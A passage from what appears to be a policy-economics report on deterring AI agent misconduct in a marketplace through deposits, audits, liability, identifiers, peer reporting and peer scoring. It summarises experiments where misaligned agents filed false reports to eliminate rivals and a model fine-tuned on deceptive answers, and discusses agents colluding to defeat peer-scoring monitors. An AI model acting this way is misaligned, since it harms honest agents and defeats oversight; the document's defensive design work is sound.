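Even the 25% rate assumes that the deposit covers one violation at a time. If audit results arrive only in the evening, a seller does better to cheat in all 20 of its transactions, since it gains $200 and loses at most $50, and the same problem arises with any penalty that can apply only once a day. If the marketplace checked transactions immediately and expelled the seller at the first detection, the seller would commit five violations on average before losing its deposit, and would break even. Without immediate checks and expulsion,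 the marketplace needs a separate deposit for each transaction that it might still audit.

Larger deposits reduce the number of audits needed, but they tie up more money. The next table assumes that each transaction has its own deposit, which stays locked for a day, and that sellers' cost of capital is 5% a year.

| Deposit per transaction | Audit rate needed | Cost of audits a day | Cost of locked money a day | Total a day |
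|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | $100,000 | $1,400 | $101,400 |
| $250 | 5% | $20,000 | $6,800 | $26,800 |
| $430 | 2.9% | $11,600 | $11,800 | $23,400 |
| $1,000 | 1.25% | $5,000 | $27,400 | $32,400 |
| $5,000 | 0.25% | $1,000 | $137,000 | $138,000 |

Becker's case for very large, very rare penalties fails when sellers must deposit the money in advance, because honest sellers have to lock it up too. The cheapest deposit here is about $430. If transactions took ten days to settle, it would fall to about $135.

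When a sanction is paid from assets instead of a deposit, the liability rule also matters. Suppose an operator with $30,000 runs an agent that has a 5% chance of leaking data and causing $100,000 of harm. A $1,200 safeguard would cut the chance to 2%, which prevents $3,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if the operator is liable for every leak, the safeguard saves it only 3% of $30,000, or $900, so it won't buy the safeguard.

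Now suppose the operator is liable only if it failed to install the safeguard. Buying one removes the whole 5% chance of losing $30,000, an expected loss of $1,500, so the operator buys it. Shavell found that, in general, a negligence rule, under which people who take proper care owe nothing, gives adequate incentives at lower levels of wealth than strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause. In this example, the negligence rule works for operators with more than $24,000 and strict liability only for those with more than $40,000. But a negligence rule requires somebody to decide what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

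Liability insurance could pay what the operator can't, but operators with few assets have little reason to buy it. An operator with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses they would never have paid themselves. Shavell also found that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions they take. An insurer of AI agents might avoid this by reading the agents' logs and charging careless operators more.

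A platform or government could instead admit only operators that own enough to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) later found that such minimum asset requirements prevent excessive participation in harmful activities, but also exclude some poorer people whose activities would have been worthwhile. On the marketplace, a high requirement would favour large firms over small sellers, even honest ones.

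### Violators who come back under a new name

Some violators have money but avoid paying because nobody can find them. Economists had often treated this as the same problem as insolvency, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose keeping the two apart. The distinction matters for setting penalties. Doubling the penalty restores deterrence if half of the sellers that the marketplace catches disappear before paying and no seller knows beforehand whether it will manage to. It adds no deterrence for a seller that has only $50, or for one that is sure it can disappear.

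On the internet, someone may be able to disappear just by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater receives 2 and the other receives −1.

If names are permanent and everyone can see past behaviour, full cooperation is possible. A player who cheats gains 1 but loses more than that when the next partner retaliates. If players can change names freely, a player can cheat, register again and meet another partner who trusts newcomers. This player collects 2 every time, because the record of cheating is attached only to abandoned names.

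Everyone could stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter cheating in theory, but one malicious player or accidental mistake would end all cooperation. In a milder version, players distrust newcomers only if an established player has just misbehaved. On the marketplace, an error in one of every 10,000 transactions would produce 20 incidents a day, so players would always distrust newcomers.

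Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement can do much better than one in which all newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Their proof assumes that players can freely take new names and that they occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a consequence of names being easy to replace, and it affects honest newcomers as well as cheats.

An entry fee lets established users trust newcomers from the start. If each violation has a 4% chance of detection, an agent that cheats until the marketplace removes it commits 25 violations on average and gains $250, so a new account must cost at least $250 to deter this. That fee would also keep out any honest seller that expected to earn less. Friedman and Resnick see this as the main drawback of fees, but they still prefer them to long registration procedures, which waste time and benefit nobody.

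A refundable deposit deters just as well and costs honest sellers much less. At 5% interest, locking up $250 costs $12.50 a year, and the seller gets the money back when it leaves. But the seller needs to have $250 at the start and to trust the marketplace to return it. A seller without the money could build up the deposit from its earnings, at $5 a day for 50 days, but until then it could gain by cheating and leaving.

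Friedman and Resnick's last proposal is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted body would give each person a single pseudonym for each community, and encryption would keep the community from learning the person's real name. Someone expelled under that pseudonym could never return. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can create thousands of agents in an afternoon. All of an operator's agents would then share one record, so expelling one for a serious violation could mean expelling them all.

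### Identifiers and logs

A shared record requires a way to connect each agent to its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes that agents attach an identifier to important actions, such as purchases. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" describing the underlying model and its past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for the agent. If someone reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier in the transaction to find the card, then ask the company hosting the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

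Identifiers would also let a platform turn agents away before they did anything wrong. The marketplace could refuse any agent whose card named no operator, or let it make only small sales. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to verify identities and enforce commitments (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025). Checks that are too expensive for small sales today may therefore become practical.

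Logs supply the evidence for a penalty. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company hosting an agent and the services the agent uses should keep records of its activity, since neither sees all of it. If an operator replaces one agent with another that has the same memory and instructions, investigators may need to combine the logs of both agents, possibly long after the first has stopped running.

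An agent can also start other agents, which may misbehave too. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no methods for determining when an agent has started another. An operator could leave risky work to agents that nobody can trace, unless each new agent carries that operator's identifier.

Some parts of this scheme are now in use. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, has agents publish a card that lists their skills and how to authenticate with them, and can name the organisation that provides them. In September, Google added a payments protocol in which a signed "mandate" records what the user authorised, which could help settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, uses cryptographic signatures to show a shop that a request comes from an approved agent. These standards help a shop identify whom it is dealing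 with, but none of them provides a common record of violations or requires a deposit. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh described the registration system that agents would need as still missing.

Identifiers also create privacy risks. As agents take over more of what people do, logs of agents' actions reveal more about their users' lives, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use these logs for surveillance. They suggest collecting less data on low-risk activities and having a third party approve requests for identifiable records. They also cite a US futures regulator's rule that collects identifying information only from traders above a certain volume, so that the regulator can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A marketplace could likewise let small sellers stay anonymous if they post a deposit and ask only large ones to name an operator. It would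 have to watch for large operators that split themselves into many small sellers.

Operators can also avoid identifiers by downloading a model and running it themselves. Companies that rent out computing power might notice a very large deployment, but probably not a small one.

It is also unclear how long a bad record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Permanent records can direct too much business to a few agents with long, clean histories. If operators can sell their records, an operator that plans to leave has a reason to behave well until the end, because a good record sells for more. But the buyer might be a cheat who wants a clean history.

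### Systems that take deposits automatically

The blockchain network Ethereum has for years penalised software by confiscating deposits. Computers called validators check and confirm its transactions, and whoever runs one must deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs two contradictory messages, for example by proposing two different blocks of transactions for the same position in the chain, the network takes part of the deposit and expels the validator, a penalty called slashing.

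Ethereum's penalty for a slashed validator has two main parts. The network immediately takes a small amount, which a May 2025 upgrade cut from 1 ether to about 0.008 ether on a 32-ether deposit. About 18 days later, it takes a further share of the deposit, equal to three times the fraction of all deposits that belonged to validators slashed in the surrounding 36 days.

| Share of all deposits slashed in the same 36 days | Further loss on a 32-ether deposit |
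|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 0.01 ether |
| 1% | About 1 ether |
| 10% | About 10 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

A validator that offends alone loses little, because it has probably suffered a fault. If a third of the network offends together, the cause may be an attack, and every offender loses its entire stake. This reverses the congestion described earlier, in which each violator becomes safer as others join in. On the marketplace, where staff can pursue only 500 cases a day, 50,000 violations would reduce the expected value of a $250 penalty to $2.50. If the penalty instead rose in proportion to the number of violations once there were more than 12,500, it would reach $1,000 at 50,000 violations, and the expected penalty would stay at $10. If cheating were universal, the penalty would have to be $4,000, so this works only if sellers have that much to lose.

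A rising penalty also discourages operators from all relying on the same software. An operator of a popular model would lose more from a faulty update than an operator of a rare one, because thousands of other agents would offend at the same time. But operators would pay the most for a provider's mistake, which none of them could have prevented.

Ethereum can punish without human reviewers because the two signed messages are enough to prove the offence. Most violations on the marketplace leave no such proof. A computer can verify that a seller signed two conflicting contracts, but deciding whether a product description was misleading requires judgement, and an automatic penalty would take deposits from honest sellers whenever that judgement was wrong.

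Computation is easier to check, because an auditor can rerun it. Suppose the marketplace pays outside companies to run a large AI model, and a company can save 50 cents on a job by secretly using a cheaper model. If each job carries a $50 deposit and a rerun always reveals the switch, rerunning 1% of jobs is enough to deter it. The reruns add about 1% to the computing bill. In practice, a model can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the auditor must allow for small differences, and a careful cheat might stay within that allowance.

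BOINC, a system through which volunteers lend their computers to scientific projects, uses a similar check without deposits. Projects can choose to have the same job sent to a second computer and the results compared. BOINC checks a computer less often in inverse proportion to its number of consecutive correct results. After 100 correct results it checks about one job in 100, and a wrong result resets the count to zero. A volunteer caught cheating loses only this record, which is a weak penalty for someone who wants to cheat once and leave.

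### Fining operators or providers

Fines suit operators and providers better than agents, because firms care about money and can fix the cause of a violation. But a small operator may have too few assets to pay a fine, and a large one may hand its risky work to a subsidiary or contractor that also has too few. Fining the provider avoids this problem, since a company that can train a frontier model can usually pay.

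A fine on the provider deters a dishonest operator only if the provider can pass it on to that operator. Suppose 1% of transactions are violations and the marketplace fines the provider $250 for each one it catches. At a 4% chance of detection, the average fine is $10 per violation, or 10 cents per transaction. A provider that can't tell which operators are dishonest will add 10 cents to the price of every transaction. A dishonest operator then pays 10 cents to make $10, and honest operators pay 99% of the fines. To change the dishonest operator's behaviour, the provider has to charge the fine to the responsible account, suspend the account or demand a deposit, which requires identifiers and logs.

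Fining the provider makes more sense when the fault is in the model. If an update makes a thousand copies cheat in all of their 20 daily transactions, the expected fines total $200,000 a day. Split among a thousand operators, that is $200 each, and none of them can repair the model. The provider can fix every copy it hosts, and owing the full amount gives it a good reason to do so quickly. It can't fix copies that operators have downloaded, so fining it for those would mainly discourage it from releasing models for download.

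Existing law may not easily reach either party. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or prevent, and that even strict product liability makes exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour. An operator that tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not know what the agent will do. If unpredictability were a defence, operators would benefit from giving vague instructions and not checking the results too closely. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models.

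UK regulators have taken the view that responsibility stays with the firms. In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), the four regulators that coordinate through the forum, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Earlier that month, Richard Nevinson, a director at the data protection regulator, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents*.

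In November the financial regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Holding managers responsible could help with the judgment-proof problem, because a manager may have a career to lose even when the firm has no money.

These statements are clearer about whom the regulators will pursue than about how a case would end. The data protection regulator had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of agents, but Neely stresses that these were enquiries and that nobody had been found in breach. The regulator also acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the DRCF had warned in April that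 autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control.

Hadfield and Koh also consider making agents liable. The law could treat an agent as a legal person, as it does a corporation, and let courts seize assets held in the agent's name. But the operator would decide how much to put in the agent's account. If the operator put in $50, the marketplace would again have to audit 25% of transactions. Lawmakers would therefore need to set a minimum, and the agent's assets would work much like a compulsory deposit from the operator.

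## Agents that report one another

Agents on the marketplace often know about violations that its auditors don't. A buyer knows whether a product matched its description, and a seller may notice that a rival's reviews all come from the same few accounts. The marketplace can use this knowledge by letting agents report one another. The reporting agent need not have taken part in the violation, unlike a cartel member that confesses in return for leniency.

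Reports can save a lot of auditing because auditors can check the reported transactions instead of a random sample. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 daily transactions are violations, buyers report one violation in 20, and the marketplace audits every report. If nobody files false reports, it carries out 100 audits a day and catches 4% of violations. To catch the same share with random audits, it would have to audit 5% of transactions, or 10,000 a day.

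### False reports against competitors

Competing agents have an obvious reason to file false reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, July 2026) tested whether they do so in three simulated environments. In the first, agents advertised products on a social network, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a lake that started with 3,000 fish, and all the agents stopped earning if the stock fell below 100.

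The advertising and chatbot simulations had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the fishing simulation had 4 to 20. Each ran for up to 15 rounds. The agents' instructions included rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies, and a notice that reporting an agent might get it banned.

Half of the agents in each run were compliant and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the misaligned agents by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They created others with instructions alone. In the mildest version, they told agents to win at all costs. In another, they hinted that agents could use the rules to get rid of rivals, and in the most explicit, they told agents to use reports to do so.

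At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, false reports made up a much larger share of the reports from fine-tuned misaligned agents than of those from compliant agents, although nobody had trained the misaligned agents to file false reports. Some wrote down their reasons, including one that decided to report an agent because their products competed directly. Compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

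In the fishing simulation, the same fine-tuned model filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that it was acting strategically in both cases. An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from the removal of those that overfish. But agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing simulation that most agents were gone within three rounds.

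### Five rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared this naive rule with four others. Under the second rule, Checked, a small language model looks at the target's last three rounds of actions and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This blocks many false reports, but each report requires a check, and a false reporter can try again in the next round.

The third rule, Backfire, also removes the reporter if the check finds no violation. This discourages floods of false reports, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

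The other two rules keep a record of each reporter's accuracy, much as the marketplace might keep a record of a seller's past violations. In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the target is checked once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a reputation of 0.3 would have to report the target three times.

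EscRepVote, the last rule, penalises each false report more heavily than the one before. The first counts as three rejected reports, the second as six and the third as nine, so the reputation is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The next table follows an agent that alternates between true and false reports. The middle column shows a simpler rule under which every false report counts three times.

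| Reports filed, half of them false | RepVote | Every false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Under RepVote, this agent can trigger a check with every second report indefinitely. Under EscRepVote, after 20 reports it would need ten more against the same target to trigger a check. An agent keeping its reputation at 2/3 could file 113 false reports out of 340 under RepVote, but only 10 under EscRepVote.

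However, EscRepVote counts mistakes against an agent permanently. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of about 0.2 after 1,000 reports, and its reputation would keep falling. The simulations were too short to show this. A marketplace that ran for years could deal with the problem by no longer counting old mistakes.

### How well the rules worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule on how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. They tested 12 settings, one for each combination of the three environments and the four kinds of misaligned agent.

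| Rule | Settings in which it scored highest | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It used less compute on checks than the Checked rule in eight of the settings.

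Backfire won more often, but only against agents whose instructions hinted at or demanded false reports. Such agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than chance, partly because it also removed compliant agents that had made mistakes. Checked did best against advertisers and chatbots instructed only to win, and RepVote did best against the fine-tuned fishers, whose reports were mostly accurate.

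A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face therefore has good reason to choose EscRepVote. But small differences in score mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with half as many repetitions, its score in one chatbot setting fell from 3.93 to 3.13.

Real platforms would also be harder to protect. The simulations divided agents into good and bad, and the misaligned agents did not try to fool the model that checked reports. No new agents could join the simulations, but on the marketplace an agent with a ruined reputation could register again and start with a score of 2/3.

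Reports were also voluntary, so agents got away with any violation that nobody reported. As a possible remedy, Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent from time to time in order to stay on the platform.

### Earning the right to post

Agents could also review each other to earn rewards they need. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which an agent pays one token to post. It can check other agents' posts before they appear, but earns tokens only when it finds a violation. If a share b of posts contain violations, finding one earns 1 ÷ b tokens, so a check earns one token on average. When 2.5% of posts contain violations, finding one earns 40 tokens.

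The number of tokens stays constant because the poster's token goes to a randomly chosen agent and another randomly chosen agent pays the checker. If there were too many tokens, no agent would need to check, and if there were too few, many agents couldn't afford to post.

When violations are accidental, the scheme has an equilibrium in which agents volunteer to check posts whenever their tokens run low. They check every post, and no bad ones appear. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything, so the platform would have to announce the first equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

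When violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible because checkers, like auditors who depend on bounties, need violations to find. The platform must instead accept a small violation rate and have agents check only some posts. If a bad post is worth κ times as much as a good one, it needs a check rate of

1 − 1 ÷ κ

A violator that is caught loses only its post and pays no fine, so agents may have to check a large share of posts to deter violations. For example, if an honest listing earns a seller $5 and a dishonest one earns $15, agents must check two-thirds of listings.

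The platform then adjusts the check rate to keep violations near its target. With a target of 1%, it would have agents check 83% of listings if 2% were bad and 33% if 0.5% were bad. It lowers the rate to make cheating profitable again, so that checkers can still earn tokens.

Alechina and colleagues rule out false reports by assuming that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once a checker points it out. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains little by leaving and returning under a new name. Choosing checkers at random limits collusion. If an operator ran 1,000 of the marketplace's 10,000 agents, they would check about a tenth of the operator's own posts. If three checkers had to approve each post, all three would be the operator's agents for only about one in 1,000 of those posts.

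In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly settled and stayed stable. The agents followed a fixed rule about when to volunteer, so the result doesn't show how language models would behave.

### Paying agents according to what others report

Many violations are hard to confirm. Deciding whether a product description is misleading, for example, takes judgement. For these cases, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, propose that a committee vote on whether to accept or reject a post. Members earn tokens for voting with a majority to reject, get nothing for voting with a majority to accept, and lose a token for voting against the majority. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of a ten-member committee is wrong on fewer than one in 2,000 posts.

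This is a form of peer scoring, also called peer prediction, which rewards agents based on how their reports compare with other agents' reports. It can reward honesty even if nobody knows the right answer, because an honest agent can use what it sees to get some idea of what others are likely to have seen.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out when peer scoring can discipline AI agents whose goals are unknown. In one of their examples, adapted here to the marketplace, two agents inspect a listing that has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither sees a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them sees the fault, and each is equally likely to do so. An agent that sees a fault therefore knows that the other saw none, while an agent that sees no fault thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw none either.

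The marketplace treats each report as a prediction of the other agent's report and scores it as

2 × (predicted probability of what the other agent reported) − (sum of the squares of the predicted probabilities)

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees no fault scores an average of 5/9 by saying so and 1/3 by inventing one. An agent that sees a fault scores an average of 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by staying silent. Honesty therefore earns 2/9 of a point more in both cases. If an agent would gain $10 from having a faulty listing approved, the marketplace must pay more than $45 a point to make honesty worthwhile.

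Bergemann and colleagues prove a much more general result. With two or more agents, a designer can turn any behaviour the agents are capable of into an equilibrium if every possible type of agent has different beliefs about the others. An agent's type includes its goals, abilities and knowledge. The designer rewards honest reports with a large enough peer score, cancels out whatever each agent would gain from acting differently, and imposes an unlimited penalty on any other action.

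These conditions are demanding because the designer has to know what each type believes, and the scores can't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one if both expect the same reports from others. The closer their beliefs, the larger the rewards must be. A provider may be able to offer such large rewards in training, where they cost no money, but a marketplace that can take only a $50 deposit can't. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a theoretical benchmark.

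Scoring may also affect what agents do next. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends peer scoring to repeated dealings, but only where the scores do not change later behaviour. A seller would break that condition if it retaliated against a rival after working out from its own score that the rival had reported it.

Experiments suggest that peer scoring can work on language models under less ideal conditions. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small "expert" model predict one model's answer to a question, with and without seeing another model's answer. The other model's answer scored higher the more it improved the prediction.

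Researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training, but they worked better than the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

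### When agents agree on the wrong answer

Peer scoring rewards agents for reports that fit together, whether or not they are true. In the example with two inspectors, honest agents score an average of 2/3. If both always report no fault, each scores 7/9. An operator that runs both agents would therefore raise their scores by having them ignore every fault, and would also get its faulty listings approved. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a single agent that lies while the others are honest, and leave collusion to further research.

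Agents run by separate operators may give matching but uninformative reports without conspiring. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. Students could save effort by grading on length or formatting, and if everyone did this, their grades would still agree. Agents on the marketplace might similarly approve every listing with a long description. The paper proves that no scoring rule that relies only on the graders' reports, without prior knowledge of what they are likely to see, can guarantee that graders do best by working honestly.

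In the committee scheme, all members could likewise vote to accept everything or to reject everything. Alechina and colleagues expect members to vote honestly because most members of a community like Wikipedia want its standards upheld. This is less likely in a marketplace where agents compete for sales.

Honest agents can also agree on a wrong answer because they make the same mistakes. If ten reviewers each miss 10% of violations independently, a majority almost never misses one, but if they are copies that all overlook the same kind of violation, the majority misses 10% too.

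Using different models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Looking inside the models helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the outputs of 15 open-weight models with probes of their internal activity. The probes reduced wrongful agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but this was because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the outputs.

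### Random audits as an anchor

A platform can deter false agreement by comparing a random share of reports with a trusted evaluation. Suppose a careful review costs an agent $2 in effort, and when the marketplace checks a report, a careful agent earns $40 more on average than a careless one. If the marketplace pays a flat rate for unchecked reports, careful work is worthwhile when the marketplace checks at least 2 ÷ 40, or 5%, of reports. This is the deterrence condition, with the saved effort as the gain from carelessness, and it holds whatever other agents do.

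Gao and colleagues found that adding peer scores can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the marketplace pays $10 for each unchecked report that matches another agent's. If everyone else is using a shortcut, a careful agent might match them only half the time, so it earns an average of $5 less on each unchecked report than it would by using the shortcut. The marketplace must then check about 16% of reports to persuade it to be careful.

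The marketplace could aim only to make honesty pay better for everyone, while leaving the shortcut possible. If careful agents matched each other 90% of the time, this would still require checking about 7%. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, spot checks with flat pay never need more checks than spot checks combined with any of the peer-scoring rules they examined. They did not cover rules that require the designer to know the agents' beliefs, such as the one from Bergemann and colleagues.

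Other designs use peer reports to reduce the number of trusted checks needed. Gao and colleagues describe one by de Alfaro and others that arranges graders in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and peer scoring gives graders in each lower layer a reason to be honest. If each agent on the marketplace were responsible for ten in the next layer, trusted evaluators could cover nearly all 10,000 agents by checking about 90 directly. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) mentions another such design, by Goel and Faltings.

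A human reviewer or a bank record is a better check on agents' reports than another copy of the same model, which may share the agents' blind spots. Random audits can also show how many violations the reports miss, as they do for automatic screening. If agents report violations in 0.5% of transactions and accurate random audits find them in 2%, the agents are missing or hiding at least three-quarters of the violations.

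## Evidence from taxpayers and from trained models

The calculations behind random audits assume that those being audited notice the audit rate and act on it. They also treat frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones as interchangeable when the expected penalty is the same, as Becker predicted for risk-neutral offenders. Tax offices have tested for decades how people respond to audits, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. Both people and models often react to the threat of a penalty, but much less reliably to its probability.

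### Taxpayers who expect an audit

In 1995, Minnesota's tax department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen people, telling them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) compared the change in their tax from the previous year with the change among people who received no letter. Recipients on low and middle incomes paid more, which suggests that some had been underpaying. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as farmers and the self-employed. Among those with little opportunity, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

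Among recipients on high incomes, reported income instead fell sharply relative to the comparison group. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggest in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* that such taxpayers may treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose a taxpayer owes $50,000 and would normally declare $46,000. If the taxpayer now expects an auditor to settle halfway between the declared and true amounts, declaring $46,000 leads to a bill of $48,000, while declaring $40,000 leads to one of $45,000. An operator that can argue with a platform's auditors about a vague rule might respond similarly to an audit notice.

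The letters were part of a wider experiment with about 47,000 taxpayers. Minnesota also tried extra help for taxpayers, a redesigned form and letters with messages about compliance (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). Blumenthal and colleagues (2001) found little or no evidence that the messages raised payments, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than the arrival of an official letter.

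Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed a larger experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, the tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the rest. The next year, it chose people at random from both groups and told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

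The first round of audits showed how much evasion depends on opportunity. The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that people hid only 0.3% of the income that third parties, such as employers and banks, had also reported to the tax office. They hid 37% of self-reported income, which no third party had reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so for every 1,000 kroner people earned, they hid about 3 of the 950 kroner reported by third parties and about 18 of the 50 that were self-reported. This matches the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, which attributes 87% of the detected evasion to self-reported income.

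Past audits and warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed the income that third parties reported. Letters that said an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters that gave a 50% chance. This is some of the best evidence that people respond to the audit rate, although both rates were far higher than most tax offices could afford.

The Danish results suggest that a marketplace should first collect independent records. If buyers pay through the marketplace, a computer can check every seller's reported sales against the payment records and detect any that are understated. The marketplace can then focus random audits on what only the seller knows, such as sales paid for elsewhere.

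An audit can also teach people that auditors miss things. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm ran a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income an audit uncovered. Effective audits raised compliance afterwards and ineffective ones lowered it. With a detection probability of 0.8, one in five audits of cheating sellers would miss the cheating, and those sellers might conclude that audits are harmless.

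### Firms that ignored the odds

Bergolo and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested whether firms weigh the odds of an audit. They worked with Uruguay's tax office to send letters to more than 20,000 firms. Some letters included estimates of the firm's chance of an audit (about 12% on average) and of the penalty (on average, about 30% on top of the evaded tax). Each estimate came from a random sample of similar firms, so some firms received higher numbers than others by chance.

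Firms that received these figures paid roughly 6% more tax than firms whose letters left them out. But firms that happened to be told a higher audit probability did not pay noticeably more than those told a lower one. The tax office also told a separate group of high-risk firms that their chance of an audit was either 25% or 50%, and both sets paid about the same. A survey showed that firms had initially overestimated the audit rate, so accurate figures should have reassured them.

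The deterrence condition predicts none of this. A firm that evades $100 pays $130 if caught, so at a 12% audit rate it pays less than $16 on average for evading. The audit rate would have to be about 77% to make evasion unprofitable. A risk-neutral firm would therefore evade as much as it could after any of these letters, and a risk-averse firm would pay more tax when the chance of an audit was 50% than when it was 25%. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that audits work rather like scarecrows, because the thought of an audit frightens firms into paying, and they neglect how likely it is.

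A platform with human operators may be able to deter violations by reminding operators that audits exist, even if the audit rate is low. But the platform can't assume that doubling a published rate will make much difference.

### Mild, frequent punishment on probation

Research on crime has long suggested that the chance of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin found good evidence that visible policing deters crime by raising the chance of arrest, but little evidence that making long prison sentences longer deters it. This favours raising the audit rate or the detection probability over raising the penalty. However, it isn't a clean test of Becker's trade-off, because the studies do not hold the expected penalty constant. The extra years on a long sentence also come so far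 in the future that many offenders may ignore them.

Hawaii tried frequent mild punishment in a probation programme called HOPE. Probationers phoned a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they had to take a random drug test, and anyone who failed or missed one soon spent a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) evaluated the programme in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Within a year, police had arrested 21% of those in the programme for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

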